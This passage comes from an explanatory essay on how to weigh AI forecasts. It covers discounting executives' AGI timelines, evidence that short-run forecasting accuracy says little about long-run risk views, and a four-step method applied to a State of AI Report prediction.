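Allowing a forecast triple its stated time before judging it wrong becomes useless for longer forecasts. In January 2025, Amodei said that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything "by 2026 or 2027", according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. Tripling the time to the end of 2027 gives late 2033, so nobody could show before then that the forecast was wrong.

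A reader commenting on Todd's 2025 article, *The case for AGI by 2030*, raised a related objection. Amodei had said that something like AGI was two to three years away, and 20 months later he gave the same estimate. A deadline that moves back as fast as time passes gives no information about when the event will happen. The commenter compared this with Musk's repeated promises of driverless Teslas. But Amodei's forecasts about coding have come much closer to being true over the same period, so the objection applies more strongly to his predictions of general intelligence than to his forecasts overall.

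Doubling the stated time gives a sensible central estimate for technical milestones that a company controls and expects within about a year. The rule is unsuitable for predictions about jobs or politics, where the predicted change may never happen.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

People who were right about last year's benchmarks may not be right about the next 20 years. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested part of this question by comparing participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their views of the risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so accurate forecasters were about as worried as inaccurate ones.

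AI Digest's survey had a similar result. Respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 scored slightly better on the benchmark questions than those who expected them sooner, but if there were no real difference between the groups, a gap at least that large would still appear about 39% of the time. The comparison also covered a narrow range of views, since 90% of respondents expected such machines by 2040. Most of those in the later group would be considered optimistic about the pace of AI progress almost anywhere else.

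People who agree about benchmark scores can also disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize. Erdil expects AGI to take decades, largely because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it. Even if both men forecast next year's scores correctly, that would not help settle their dispute.

Short-run results are still useful where two views predict different things. The tournament's specialists gave each of AI's four achievements two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the achievements were independent, they would favour the specialists' view by about 65 to one. But all four probably happened because language models improved faster than expected, so about three to one is more realistic. That is a good reason to lean towards the specialists on the pace of AI, but it isn't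 evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

A further test of the two groups, due in 2030, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%. If he hasn't, both groups will have almost perfect scores, so readers will learn very little. If he has, the specialists will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did.

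Good forecasters also underestimate progress when it speeds up. Ajeya Cotra placed third among the 421 people in AI Digest's survey, but by early March 2026 she had publicly said that her new forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

### How to read a new forecast

The State of AI Report predicts in its latest edition that, within about a year, a team of AI systems choosing its own research agenda will beat human-led research on AI models, given equal time and computing power. A reader can assess this or any other public forecast in four steps.

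1. *Find the record.* Look for earlier forecasts on the same kind of question, and make sure that the list includes the failures. A founder told Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market, but founders whose AI lost the $35 have less reason to mention it. An open admission of error, such as de Neufville's that AI forecasters had improved more than he expected, is a good sign. The State of AI Report publishes its failures. Its full hits make up 48% of all its graded predictions and 20% of the latest ten, so a reader could start at about 35%.
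2. *Adjust the date.* If a company leader promises a technical result within a year, double the time. If a panel of experts or superforecasters predicts a benchmark score, expect it sooner, and check the trend line to see how much sooner. The State of AI Report's success rate already reflects its missed deadlines, so this forecast needs no further adjustment.
3. *Check the interest.* Find out whether the forecaster gains from being believed, or merely from being noticed. Nathan Benaich, who leads the report, invests in AI companies. But his earlier predictions had the same bias, if there is one, so a reader who starts from their success rate should not subtract anything more for it.
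4. *Look for what the forecaster could not show.* With an insider, ask whether the argument works from public evidence alone, and whether a redaction statement explains what is missing. An outsider may be unable to see the result. An AI company would probably have to run this contest on its own computers, and it might never publish the outcome. The prediction could come true without anybody outside knowing.

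METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has sped up is a reason to go higher than 35%, and the risk that nobody publishes the contest is a reason to go lower. A reader who thinks the second reason is stronger might settle on 25%. If she writes that number down now, she can score it next autumn. Her score will be 0.56 if the State of AI Report grades the prediction a hit and 0.06 if it does not.
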